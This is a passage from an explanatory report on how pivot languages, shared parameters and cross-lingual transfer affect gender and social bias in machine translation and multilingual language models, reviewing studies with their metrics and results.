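In Hindi, the errors also favoured the father's side of the family. The five models were right about paternal relatives 43 percentage points more often than about the matching maternal ones. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, called a maternal grandmother *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother. In Tamil, where four of the five pairs of relatives share a single word, the difference was still 9 points, so only differences well above 9 points mean much. English kinship terms don't distinguish between the two sides, so the pattern in Hindi may come from Hindi text. Pardasani and Singh make no claim about the cause, and they tested message writing, not translation.

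### A test with three bridges

Cabrera and Niehues measured how using a bridge language affects gender in translation. They made three training sets from transcripts and translations of TED talks in ten European languages (Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian and Spanish). One set had English on one side of every sentence pair, another had German, and the third had Spanish. None of the sets paired French with Italian. Each translation direction had between 102,000 and 267,000 sentences.

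The model trained on each set translated between French and Italian both in two steps, through its bridge language, and in one zero-shot step. Each model used the same parameters for both routes, so a difference between them comes from the route and not from the training.

The test had 278 sentences, each available in both French and Italian, which gave 556 translations. Speakers describe themselves in 120 of the sentences and someone else in the other 158. The source always makes the person's gender clear.

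To score a translation, Cabrera and Niehues compared each gender-marked word with a correct reference translation and with a copy in which they had reversed the gender. If C words match the correct reference, W match the reversed one and N match neither, then

accuracy = C / (C + W + N)

Suppose a woman says she felt alienated, intimidated and judged, and the reference has *isolée*, *intimidée* and *jugée*. A system that writes *isolée*, *intimidé* and *condamnée* scores one out of three. *Condamnée* is correctly feminine, but it counts as a miss because it differs from the reference word. About a third of the words in the English-bridge results matched neither reference, so the accuracies understate how often the models got the gender right.

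The gender gap then compares the accuracy for feminine words with the accuracy for masculine ones:

gender gap = 1 − (lower accuracy / higher accuracy)

A gap of 0 means the model did equally well for both genders, and a gap near 1 means it got almost nothing right for one of them. A model that gets only 5% right for each gender also has a gap of 0, so the gap is only useful alongside the accuracies.

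When women described themselves and the model pivoted through English, accuracy was 19.2%. For men it was 48.7%, so the gap is

1 − (19.2 / 48.7) = 0.61

With Spanish as the bridge, the figures were 29.4% and 45.7%:

1 − (29.4 / 45.7) = 0.36

A little of this narrowing comes from a drop in masculine accuracy. If that accuracy had stayed at 48.7%, the Spanish gap would have been 0.40, so most of the improvement comes from better translations of what women said.

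| Bridge and route, speakers describing themselves | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, pivoting | 19.2% | 48.7% | 0.61 |
| English, zero-shot | 20.2% | 48.2% | 0.58 |
| German, pivoting | 18.4% | 49.8% | 0.63 |
| German, zero-shot | 15.1% | 51.1% | 0.70 |
| Spanish, pivoting | 29.4% | 45.7% | 0.36 |
| Spanish, zero-shot | 23.8% | 50.6% | 0.53 |

Cabrera and Niehues conclude that pivoting becomes fairer than zero-shot translation as the bridge marks gender more richly. The German and Spanish rows fit that conclusion, but German did no better than English despite having three grammatical genders. A likely reason is that German adjectives take no ending after a verb, so *ich fühlte mich ausgeschlossen* ("I felt excluded") is the same for a woman and a man. Spanish, like Italian and French, does mark gender on these adjectives. The fairness of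 pivoting seems to depend on whether the bridge marks gender in the same sentences as the source and target, and a language can have grammatical gender without doing so.

Spanish is also closely related to French and Italian, and this experiment can't separate the effect of that relationship from the effect of Spanish's gender endings. Testing a bridge language that has similar endings but belongs to another family would help to separate them.

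The gaps were much smaller when speakers described someone else. English can preserve the person's gender in a sentence like "my dad felt alienated", because "dad" is masculine. On these sentences, pivoting through English gave a gap of 0.32, while zero-shot translation gave 0.25. With Spanish the gaps were 0.18 and 0.14, and with German the zero-shot gap was also slightly smaller. The advantage of pivoting through German or Spanish therefore applies only to speakers talking about themselves.

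Only 64 of the test sentences have a woman describing herself, and each bridge language had only one training set, so the difference between 19.2% and 20.2% could easily be chance. The drop from 0.61 to 0.36 is harder to explain by chance.

All ten languages are well resourced, but the amount of training data was closer to a low-resource setting, since Alastruey and colleagues would class a language with 100,000 to 270,000 sentence pairs as low-resource. However, French and Italian have the same alphabet and similar grammar and vocabulary, and the text was clean, so the result may not hold for a pair like Konkani and Tetun.

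### Making the direct route less tied to particular languages

Zero-shot translation doesn't automatically keep the speaker's gender. The decoder that writes French has learned from representations of English sentences, and may not pick up a gender clue that the encoder stores in some specifically Italian way. Cabrera and Niehues therefore tried three changes in training that make representations less dependent on the source language:

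- They removed a residual connection, a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output, from the middle layer of the encoder. This loosens the tie between the representation and the word order of the source.
- They added a penalty during training when a sentence and its translation had dissimilar representations.
- They trained a classifier to identify the source language from the representation, and penalised the translation model when the classifier succeeded.

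They tested each change alone and also combined the first with each of the other two. The unmodified zero-shot model with the English bridge produced translations that were as close to the gender-reversed references as to the correct ones, as measured by BLEU. All five modified models came closer to the correct references. The figures in the table come from the best model, which combined the removed connection with the language classifier.

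Even so, the model had a gap of 0.58 with English as the bridge, so the changes left most of the problem in place. They also improved translation in general, which may explain some of the better handling of gender.

A developer who asks a general language model for a direct translation may still get some of the effects of an English bridge. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that such models make most decisions about meaning in a representation space close to English, even when they read and write other languages, though the extent varies by model. This internal representation can hold more information than an English sentence, so less may be lost than with an actual English bridge, but developers would have to test how much survives.

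### Related languages as bridges

If Spanish worked well because it resembles French and Italian, a larger related language might be a good bridge for a low-resource language. Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, translating English into Konkani with Marathi as the helper, and into Tunisian Arabic with Modern Standard Arabic. They gave two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the English sentence, its translation into the related language and, in most runs, a few worked examples.

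The related language helped little. The best Konkani result rose from 29.6 to 30.3 on chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 based mainly on matching strings of letters. The other model's best chrF++ score for Konkani fell from 21.3 to 17.7, although its BLEU score improved. Results for Tunisian Arabic barely changed, and none of the differences that Ramasethu and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The Marathi and Arabic translations came from an existing parallel collection, so a real system, which would have to produce its own, might do worse. The study measured only translation quality and did not check whether the translations preserved gender or respect.

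When asked for Konkani with neither examples nor a related translation, the models often wrote something like Marathi or Hindi. If a larger neighbour's words can replace those of the smaller language, its conventions of respect could also enter this way, although nobody measured that here.

Hindi is a natural candidate to connect other South Asian languages, and Talwar and Laasri (2025), in *Pivot Language for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, used it to improve translation from Nepali into English. Hindi has grammatical gender, but a fluent Hindi sentence can still leave a person's gender unclear. In the usual Hindi translation of "She completed the project", the verb agrees with the word for "project", which is masculine, and the pronoun can mean either "he" or "she". Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, tested this on 15,750 English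 sentences that state a person's gender. By their automatic measure, the correct gender could be recovered from only 11% of translations by GPT-4o-mini and 16% of those by Sarvam, an Indian system. Polite forms also hid the person's gender.

Savi and colleagues chose sentences likely to cause problems, and they didn't translate onward from Hindi. Still, any system that used those Hindi sentences as a bridge would have to guess, just as a system translating from English into French does.

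### Weighing the options

The choice should start with the distinctions that both the source and target languages mark. Italian and French both mark the speaker's gender, and Northern Sami and Hindi both distinguish between kinds of uncle. English is a poor bridge for either pair because it marks neither distinction. For a genderless target such as Basque, gender is a weak reason to avoid English, but respect and kinship may still be reasons.

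A developer can test a candidate bridge language before building the second step by translating pairs of source sentences that differ only in the distinction being tested, such as *esclusa* and *escluso*. If both sentences in a pair become the same bridge sentence, no later system can tell them apart without extra information. This test requires no speaker of the target language, and it would reveal the German and Hindi problems, which a list of grammatical features would miss.

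Using a bridge language other than English usually lowers translation quality somewhat. *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation* (2025) compared four bridges for Korean to Italian using the *No Language Left Behind* model. English scored 14.8 BLEU, Spanish 13.9, Croatian 12.3 and Ukrainian 12.0. On COMET, a learned score that depends more on meaning than on exact wording, Spanish scored 83.7 and English 81.5. Another large language can therefore be a realistic bridge, but a smaller one lowers quality more. English is also not always the best choice for quality. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) presents a method for picking a bridge when translating single words. Out of 15 language pairs, it chose English for nine with one model and for six with another.

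The availability of translators can also favour a bridge language other than English, as it did for Mískito and K'iche'. For *BOUQuET*, Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025) wrote test sentences in seven languages other than English so that a Quechua speaker, for example, could translate from Spanish. Parallel data collected this way lets Spanish serve as a bridge, and human translators don't have to work out details that English had dropped.

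When the source and target languages share important distinctions, any budget for new data is better spent on sentences that pair them directly. The Portuguese–Spanish experiment by Johnson and colleagues suggests that a fairly small amount can be enough. For Czech and Ukrainian, Popel and colleagues gathered sentence pairs from volunteers and public collections within weeks, then added back-translations of 50 million Czech and 58 million Ukrainian sentences. Few low-resource languages have that much text. For them, a modest set of direct pairs could focus on first-person sentences, forms of address and talk about relatives, where translating through a bridge language is most likely to lose what the speaker said.

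## Choosing how much of the model languages share

The developer of a model that translates directly between two low-resource languages must decide how many parameters the languages share. Johnson and colleagues' system uses the same encoder and decoder for every language. A developer can instead give each language its own encoder and decoder, or share only some of the layers, the successive steps in which a model transforms its internal numbers. More sharing lets the model apply more of what it learned from high-resource languages to a low-resource one, but it may also carry over more stereotypes.

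### What sharing gives a small language

Each sentence pair in the training data adjusts the parameters that process it. In a fully shared model, pairs in every language adjust the same parameters, so a language with 50,000 pairs benefits from what the model learns from millions of pairs in other languages. For instance, the model may not need many examples in that language to learn that a pronoun usually refers to someone already mentioned.

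Social associations could spread in the same way. Suppose a model trains on 50 million sentence pairs for one language and 50,000 for another. Unless the developer rebalances the data, 999 of every 1,000 examples come from the language with more data. If that language's texts mostly describe nurses as women, the shared parameters may link nurses with women, and the other language may have too few sentences about nurses to weaken that link.

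A developer can also start from a parent model. *WECHSEL* (Minixhofer, Paischer and Rekabsaz, 2021) did this with English language models, keeping a model's inner parameters and replacing its English vocabulary with tokens from the new language. The method starts each new token from a weighted average of the ten English tokens closest to it in meaning, whereas Zoph and colleagues had matched new words to old ones at random. A Sundanese word for "nurse" might therefore start out close to the English "nurse" and inherit any link to "she" that the English model has learned.

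A model's perplexity is lower when it predicts unseen text better. With about 0.1 gigabytes of Sundanese text, a model that started from random values reached a perplexity of 149, and one that started from an English model's values reached 112. For Uyghur, the figures were 43 and 34. The advantage of starting from English tended to be larger when there was less training text.

Minixhofer and colleagues warn that the method very probably transfers the English model's biases too, though they didn't test this. The warning is plausible, because the languages that gain the most from the English parameters also have the least text to overwrite them with. But these models only predict text in one language, so even if the biases transfer, they may not survive further training and then affect translations.

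### Shared and separate systems trained on the same data

In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues compared systems in which languages share the whole model with systems in which they share none of it. They trained both kinds on European Parliament proceedings in English, French, German and Spanish, with about two million sentence pairs for each combination of languages. They then trained both again with one million English–Russian pairs added.

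They tested translation out of English with WinoMT, a set of sentences in which a pronoun usually reveals a worker's gender. Gender accuracy is the percentage of translations that give the worker the right gender. The male–female gap measures how much better a system does for men than for women, and the stereotype gap how much better it does for workers who fit a stereotype, such as male developers, than for those who don't. These are the results with Russian included:

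| From English into | System | Gender accuracy | Male–female gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Shared | 51.65 | 28.48 | 6.82 |
| German | Separate | 65.48 | 8.62 | 8.09 |
| Spanish | Shared | 44.78 | 43.35 | 6.82 |
| Spanish | Separate | 57.90 | 14.60 | 21.47 |
| French | Shared | 43.67 | 36.86 | 2.34 |
| French | Separate | 49.10 | 21.51 | 11.43 |
| Russian | Shared | 35.44 | 33.00 | 6.32 |
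| Russian | Separate | 32.07 | 36.01 | 11.62 |

Separate modules raised accuracy by 13 to 14 points for German and Spanish and by about 5 for French. For Russian, accuracy fell by about 3 points, and neither system did well. The stereotype gap widened in all four languages, most in Spanish.

The shared Spanish system's stereotype gap is probably small because the system used masculine forms for nearly every occupation, so the gap is not a sign of fairness. A system that always used the masculine would treat every occupation alike, so its gap would be close to zero. Its accuracy would be 47%, because 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences are about men. The shared system scored slightly below that and did far better for men than for women. The separate system followed the pronoun more often, but mostly when the pronoun agreed with the stereotype.

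The stereotype gap grew when Costa-jussà and colleagues separated the modules. If sharing had imported the stereotypes, the gap should have shrunk. Sharing may still have contributed, because the shared system's masculine default could have hidden stereotypes that it had also learned. But the clearest harm from sharing in this experiment is a stronger masculine default, and there was still plenty of stereotyping after separation.

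The large gains also depend on Russian. Without it, separation improved accuracy by only 2.4 points for German, 2.5 for Spanish and 0.3 for French. A later version of the study, *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), left Russian out and so includes only these smaller gains. Adding Russian lowered the shared system's accuracy for Spanish from 51.67 to 44.78 and raised the separate system's from 54.19 to 57.90. It could affect the separate system because all of that system's decoders, including the Russian one, use the same English encoder. The study gives only one result for each system, so it is unclear how much of these shifts would recur in another training run.

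Costa-jussà and colleagues also trained separate systems on one language pair each. The English–German system had an accuracy of 64.10, well above both shared systems, which suggests that sharing considerably reduced accuracy for that pair. But the English–French system scored only 42.18, below both shared systems. Sharing therefore doesn't always make gender translation less accurate than training on a single pair.

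### What probing and attention can explain

To find out why separate modules preserved gender better, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the worker's gender from the encoder's representation of either the occupation or the word "the" before it. "The" has no gender, so the probe can succeed on that word only if the encoder has added information from elsewhere in the sentence. The probe was more accurate on both words for the separate system than for the shared one.

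They also measured attention, meaning how much each source word contributes to the next word the decoder writes. The 2022 version examined 100 sentences, looking at attention when the system chose the article before the occupation. The shared system drew more on "the" and the occupation, while the separate system drew more on the rest of the sentence, which contains the pronoun. The paper's explanation is that shared parameters have to suit every language, so the model discards details that only some languages need, such as gender.

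On this account, sharing parts of the model between languages causes harm by losing a clue that would have overridden the stereotype or the default. To fix this, a developer might make the encoder preserve the clue, whereas an association learned in another language would need a different fix.

The evidence for the account is only suggestive. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the decoder uses it. Adding Russian changed the probe's accuracy only slightly, with results ranging from a 1% gain to a 3% loss, although translation accuracy changed much more. The attention evidence is also mixed. In one decoder layer, the English–German system concentrated its attention more than the shared system did, yet it was far more accurate. Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of gender information already in the English–German system's representation of "the".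 That may be right, but it means that concentrated attention can accompany either good or bad results. A firmer test would be to alter the representations or the attention and check whether the translations change.

Some errors can't come from sharing, because they also appeared in the systems trained on a single language pair. For example, all the systems often translated male nurses as women in German, where the everyday word for a nurse, *Krankenschwester*, contains the word for "sister".

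### Aligning words to English or to another language

Developers can also train representations for each language separately and connect them afterwards. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses have similar lists. After training embeddings for two languages, a developer can align them by moving one set into the space of the other, so that *doctora* lies near "doctor". *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) found that the choice of target space affects how much gender bias the embeddings show.

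They collected 257 pairs of masculine and feminine occupation words, and measured how far each form lies from words such as "he" or "she" in the same language. The bias score is

bias = average of |distance(masculine form, masculine words) − distance(feminine form, feminine words)|

If *doctor* were 0.50 from the Spanish masculine words and *doctora* 0.58 from the feminine ones, the pair would contribute a difference of 0.08 to the average. A score of 0 means that both forms in every pair are equally close to the words for their own gender.

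| Embeddings | Before alignment | In English space | In Spanish space | In German space | In French space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.084 | – | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Spanish | 0.080 | 0.089 | – | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| German | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.071 | – | 0.080 |
| French | 0.097 | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.080 | – |

Moving embeddings into English space raised the bias score in all three cases, though only the Spanish increase was statistically significant. Moving them into the space of a grammatical gender language lowered the score every time. The result for Turkish, the only genderless language in the study, is less concerning, since its score was 0.0719 before alignment with English and 0.0720 after. Moving English into Turkish space reduced the bias in English, but word translation accuracy dropped to 53%, compared with around 80% for most pairings of the other languages.

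The same choice affected a program that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Zhao and colleagues trained it on English biographies, adapted it to Spanish, and compared its accuracy for men and women. They removed names and pronouns and balanced the number of men and women in each occupation. The average difference in accuracy between men and women was 8.0 points with both languages in English space, 4.9 in French space and 4.1 in German space. But English space also gave the highest overall accuracy, at 39.2%, compared with 37.6% for French and 34.1% for German. Before they balanced the data, the difference between men and women was smaller in English space (2.8 points) than in Spanish space (3.5).

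Aligning other languages to English is therefore not neutral, but these results don't establish that it transfers English stereotypes. The bias score may partly reflect grammar, or how rarely some feminine forms appear in text. The study also didn't involve translation, and most current systems learn all their languages together instead of aligning embeddings that have already been trained.

### Whether language models work through English

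A general language model used for translation shares most of its parameters across languages. If it makes most decisions about meaning in a representation space close to English, as *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found, English associations might affect a translation between two other languages.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for this in Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English. A model normally turns its internal numbers into word probabilities only after the last layer. The researchers applied that step after earlier layers too, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word was most probable at each layer. When a model was asked to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese, the most probable word was "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese word in the last ones. When the largest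 version, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, no language stood out in the first 40 layers. English then dominated until layer 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten.

Llama 2 may not be translating into English first. Much of the information in the middle layers has no direct bearing on the next word, so the logit lens can't detect it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They used short prompts with single-word answers and left the effect on bias for later research.

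*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with a method that identifies which language's typical internal states a given state most resembles. On the same states, the second method found less English. English was also weaker in Aya-23 and Apertus, two more multilingual models, than in Llama 2. How "English" a model appears therefore depends partly on the measuring method, and Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which method is closest to the truth.

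Their 27 languages include no very low-resource ones, which other evidence suggests may behave differently. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues found in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) that the internal structure of low-resource languages differs more from English than that of high-resource languages. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models solving reasoning problems converge on an English-centred internal process, particularly in high-resource languages. English-like processing may therefore affect French more than Wolof, even though Wolof depends more on transfer. Neither study measured stereotypes or translation, and a greater distance from English could also simply mean that a model handles the language badly.

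### One shared store of stereotypes, or many

The simplest explanation for imported stereotypes is that the model has a single set of associations, learned mostly from English text, that affects its output in every language. If that were right, a developer could remove an association once, using English examples, and expect it to weaken in every other language.

In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) studied multilingual BERT, an older language model, using biographies in English, French and Spanish. A probe trained to recognise gender from French biographies was correct for 98.1% of English ones, almost as good as the 99.3% for a probe trained on English. This suggests the model represents gender in much the same way across these languages.

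They then tried to erase gender by finding the direction in the model's numbers that best separated men from women, removing it, and repeating the process 100 times. When they used English data to remove gender from English biographies, accuracy at predicting gender fell to 53.7%, no better than always guessing the more common gender. When they used Spanish data instead, accuracy on English was still 98.1%. The languages share their few strongest gender directions, but each also has weaker ones of its own, which are enough to recover the gender. A correction learned in English could therefore leave much of the problem in other languages.

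Gender information isn't a stereotype, though, since a model needs it to translate "she" correctly. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, by Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, covers stereotypes themselves. The study used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2) and questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about age, disability, gender and other social categories. One question describes a grandson struggling with a phone app, and the stereotyped answer is that his grandfather was the one who struggled.

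Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama to tell whether a text ended with the correct answer or the stereotyped one. The probes worked best in the middle layers, for example about halfway through Llama. They also estimated how much each layer affected the model's choice of answer, and found that the final layer had the most influence in all three models. The distance between the two peaks was 36% of the model's depth in Qwen, 48% in Gemma and 53% in Llama. A developer who edits the layer where a stereotype is easiest to detect may therefore be editing the wrong layer.

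These percentages measure the distance between peaks, and the information can still have an effect between them. In Llama, its influence was detectable by layer 11, before the probes peaked at layer 15. The test also only approximates influence, because it estimates the effect of changing a layer without making each change.

For a more direct test, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal numbers into many smaller features. They chose features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, turned them off one at a time, and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch. They counted a feature as acting alike across languages if

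variation between languages / average size of the effect < 0.5

A feature with effects of −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 in the three languages would count, because its ratio is about 0.2, but one with effects of 0, −0.02 and −0.10 would not, because its ratio is above 1.

Only 6% to 18% of the features passed, depending on the model and the autoencoder. The 18% came from an autoencoder trained on English for Llama, while one trained on several languages for the same model gave 7%. The two autoencoders also differ in other ways, so the share reflects the tools as much as Llama. No feature behaved the same way across all the social categories. Turning features off sometimes increased bias. For disability, it raised the average bias with one autoencoder and lowered it with another.

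Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested only well-resourced languages, and one feature at a time, so several features that look specific to one language could still jointly contribute to a common association. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with a single store that affects every language equally. They fit better with partly shared information that the model uses differently for each language. Some associations could still be imported, but one correction might not work for every language.

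### How much to share when text is scarce

In the experiments by Costa-jussà and colleagues, systems with separate modules matched or beat the shared ones in BLEU for every language. Even Russian, which had the least data, scored 23.9 with separate modules and 20.3 with shared ones. But a million sentence pairs is the upper limit of what Alastruey and colleagues call low-resource. With 40,000 pairs, a separate encoder and decoder would have very little to learn from, and the results for Sundanese and Uyghur suggest that translation quality drops substantially when a language with little text doesn't share parameters with others. Full separation is probably not realistic for the languages with the least text.

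Minixhofer and colleagues cite earlier research on the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model's performance drops once it covers more than a certain number of languages. A developer could instead share parameters within a smaller group of languages, or copy them from a larger model and then continue training on the low-resource language alone. The second option stops later English sentences from shaping the new model, but it keeps any associations already in the copied parameters.

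The direction of translation should also guide the choice. Nearly all WinoMT sentences reveal the worker's gender, so a system can improve its score by preserving that clue. The Bengali sentence about the doctor contains no such clue, so a separate Bengali encoder would preserve no more gender information than a shared one.

A separate decoder has a better chance of helping with translation into Bengali. It would learn when to use *shey* or *teeni* from Bengali sentences alone. The developer could still share the encoder, which processes the source sentence but doesn't produce the Bengali words. This would work only if there were enough Bengali text to train the decoder and most of it were written by Bengali writers, not translated from English.

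## Testing whether transfer itself adds bias

To find out whether sharing a model between languages makes translations more biased, a developer needs to compare matched systems with and without transfer, as in the invented example about traders and nurses. Many tests also use pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, so any difference in the output must come from the group.

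Costa-jussà and colleagues came close to this design when they compared shared and separate translation systems. Most other researchers have studied languages with plenty of text and used tasks that are easier to score, such as rating a sentence's sentiment. Their results conflict, and they are indirect evidence about low-resource translation.

### What the two systems must have in common

Adding a second language to a model's training data also changes either the total amount of text or the amount in the first language. Suppose a developer has 50 million words of Bengali and wants to know what adding English does. If the developer adds 50 million words of English, the bilingual model trains on twice as much text as a Bengali-only model. If the developer instead keeps the total at 50 million words, split evenly between the two languages, the bilingual model trains on half as much Bengali.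 For low-resource languages, developers usually take the first approach and add English to whatever local text exists.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, made both comparisons. They trained 40 small language models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Persian and Indonesian. They then placed 1,000 English concepts on 50 scales, such as one from red to white, to see whether a concept like "wedding dress" moved when the model had also learned another language. Two English-only models differ a little if they start from different random values, so the researchers subtracted that variation.

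The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than ordinary variation in all 32 comparisons, although some of the estimates were imprecise. When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16 or 0.18, depending on whether they were trained on the same documents. When both had the same total training, so that the bilingual model got half as much English, it was 0.53 or 0.32. The choice of what to match changed the apparent effect by a factor of two or three. The study measured change in any direction, so it shows that a second language can alter associations in the first, but not that it makes them more stereotyped.

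Results for one language pair may not apply to another. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared bilingual and monolingual models trained on equal amounts of target-language data and found that the benefit of the second language depended on the language pair and the direction.

### Two studies with opposite results

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tested systems that rate a text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They built three kinds of system for Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English:

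| System | Text it first learned from | Reviews it learned to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | The target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Multilingual, local reviews | Many languages | The same 200,000 |
| Multilingual, English reviews | Many languages | About 2 million in English |

The first two systems differ in their underlying language model, and the last two differ in the reviews, so comparing all three can suggest which step added the bias.

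The test sentences came in pairs such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating", which should get the same rating. For race and immigration, the pairs contrasted names or group terms chosen for each country. The bias score is

bias = average of (rating for the privileged group − rating for the other group)

A score of 0.12 would mean, for example, that the system rated 12 of every 100 sentences one point lower when they mentioned the less privileged group.

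Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that cross-lingual transfer usually increases bias. They describe nine combinations of language and type of bias. Bias was higher than in the monolingual system in five, about the same in two and lower in two. Racial bias was more common than gender bias and usually larger, and on average it never favoured the minority group. More of the increases came from the multilingual language model than from the English reviews, but the reviews mattered more for Chinese gender bias and Spanish racial bias.

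Imported English attitudes don't seem to explain all of this. In Japanese, the monolingual system had almost no gender bias, while the multilingual ones rated sentences about men lower. Transfer also increased gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese, where few words change form to match a person's gender, and reduced it in Spanish and German, where many do. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the languages' grammar.

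The results for race are somewhat more consistent with imported stereotypes. Bias rose in German, where the test included groups such as Arabs, who are also stereotyped in other Western languages. It did not rise in Japanese, where the test covered groups such as Okinawans. Still, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues leave open whether the scores rose because stereotypes transferred between languages or because of some side effect of multilingual training.

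The opposite result mentioned earlier comes from *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, by Nie, Fromm and colleagues. They trained six language models of about 2.7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 52 billion tokens. Five used a single language (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish), and the sixth used all five.

One of the two tests, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and checks whether the model gives the stereotyped one a higher probability. The other, BBQ, has multiple-choice questions, such as who is bad at maths, and one of the three choices is that the answer can't be determined from the text. The multilingual model did better on both.

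### Why the results may differ

The multilingual model in the second study was trained on only a fifth as much text in each language as its monolingual counterpart, and seems to have learned each language less well. On Belebele, a reading test with four answers per question, it scored between 27% and 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The monolingual models scored between 32% and 35%. A model that has learned less of a language may also pick up fewer of its stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues found support for this in *EuroGEST*, where gender stereotypes were stronger in larger models and generally stronger in the languages a model officially supported.

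The BBQ test also favours a model that declines to answer. The multilingual model did much better than the monolingual ones on questions where the text left the answer unclear, but worse where the text gave the answer. An invented example shows how this can affect a bias score:

| 100 unclear questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "The text doesn't say" | 20 | 60 |
| Stereotyped answer | 50 | 25 |
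| Opposite answer | 30 | 15 |

When either model names someone, it chooses the stereotyped answer 62.5% of the time. BBQ's score for unclear questions is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

This gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for Model A and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for Model B. Model B's score is half of Model A's, although the stereotype is equally strong in both. Most translation systems can't decline in this way, so Model B's tendency to decline might not help at all when the target sentence needs "he" or "she". A sentiment system also has to rate every sentence, which could be one reason Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues saw more bias.

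The studies also tested models at different stages of training. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained existing language models further to rate reviews, while Nie and colleagues tested theirs without this step. Nie and colleagues cite earlier work by Levy and others in which multilingual training amplified bias more at the later stage than at the first. But the difference in stage can't explain everything, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues traced most of their increases in bias to the first stage.

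Each study is an imperfect guide to low-resource translation. The first used models whose original training text differed in uncontrolled ways, and the second matched its models closely by removing local text. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

### Stereotypes that leak between languages

Even if a multilingual model is no more biased overall, it may have exchanged some local stereotypes for foreign ones. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, looked for such exchanges in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. They asked people in the United States, Russia, China and India how their societies see 30 groups, such as immigrants, feminists and housewives. Participants rated each group on 16 scales, such as cold to warm. Of the 286 participants,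 151 passed the quality checks.

For each language, they then estimated how well several things predicted a multilingual model's associations:

model's associations in Hindi = effects of American, Russian, Chinese and Indian opinion + effect of a Hindi-only model + constant

The Hindi-only model represents what a model would learn from Hindi text alone. If American opinion still helps predict the multilingual model's Hindi associations after accounting for the other terms, Cao and colleagues count this as leakage from English to Hindi.

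Cao and colleagues tested mBERT, mT5 and GPT-3.5 in four languages, which gives 36 possible routes from one language to another. Twelve showed significant leakage, where chance alone would produce one or two. Seven of the twelve were in GPT-3.5, including leakage from English into all three other languages. Across the three models, Hindi received leakage through the most routes, with four. They suggest that this may be because Hindi is the only low-resource language in the study, though it has far more text than most languages described that way.

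Stereotypes also leaked between languages in both directions. GPT-3.5 associated several groups more strongly with "religious" in English and Russian, which matched Indian opinion. Chinese participants saw immigrants quite favourably, but the model's associations in Chinese included "threatening" and "dishonest", in line with Russian and American opinion.

This is the most direct evidence that particular stereotypes cross languages, but it is correlational. Cao and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-3.5 without English, so they used small monolingual models to estimate what it would have learned from one language. Those small models may miss associations that a larger model could have found in Hindi text, and the calculation might then attribute those associations to another country. On average, 39% of participants outside the United States used American social media, so American opinion may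 already have influenced theirs. The leakage effects were also smaller than those of the monolingual models.

### Different stereotypes in English and Swahili

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) compared how GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each completed 4,900 pairs of unfinished sentences in English and Swahili, such as "If a woman was successful, people would think...". Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each completion contained a stereotype.

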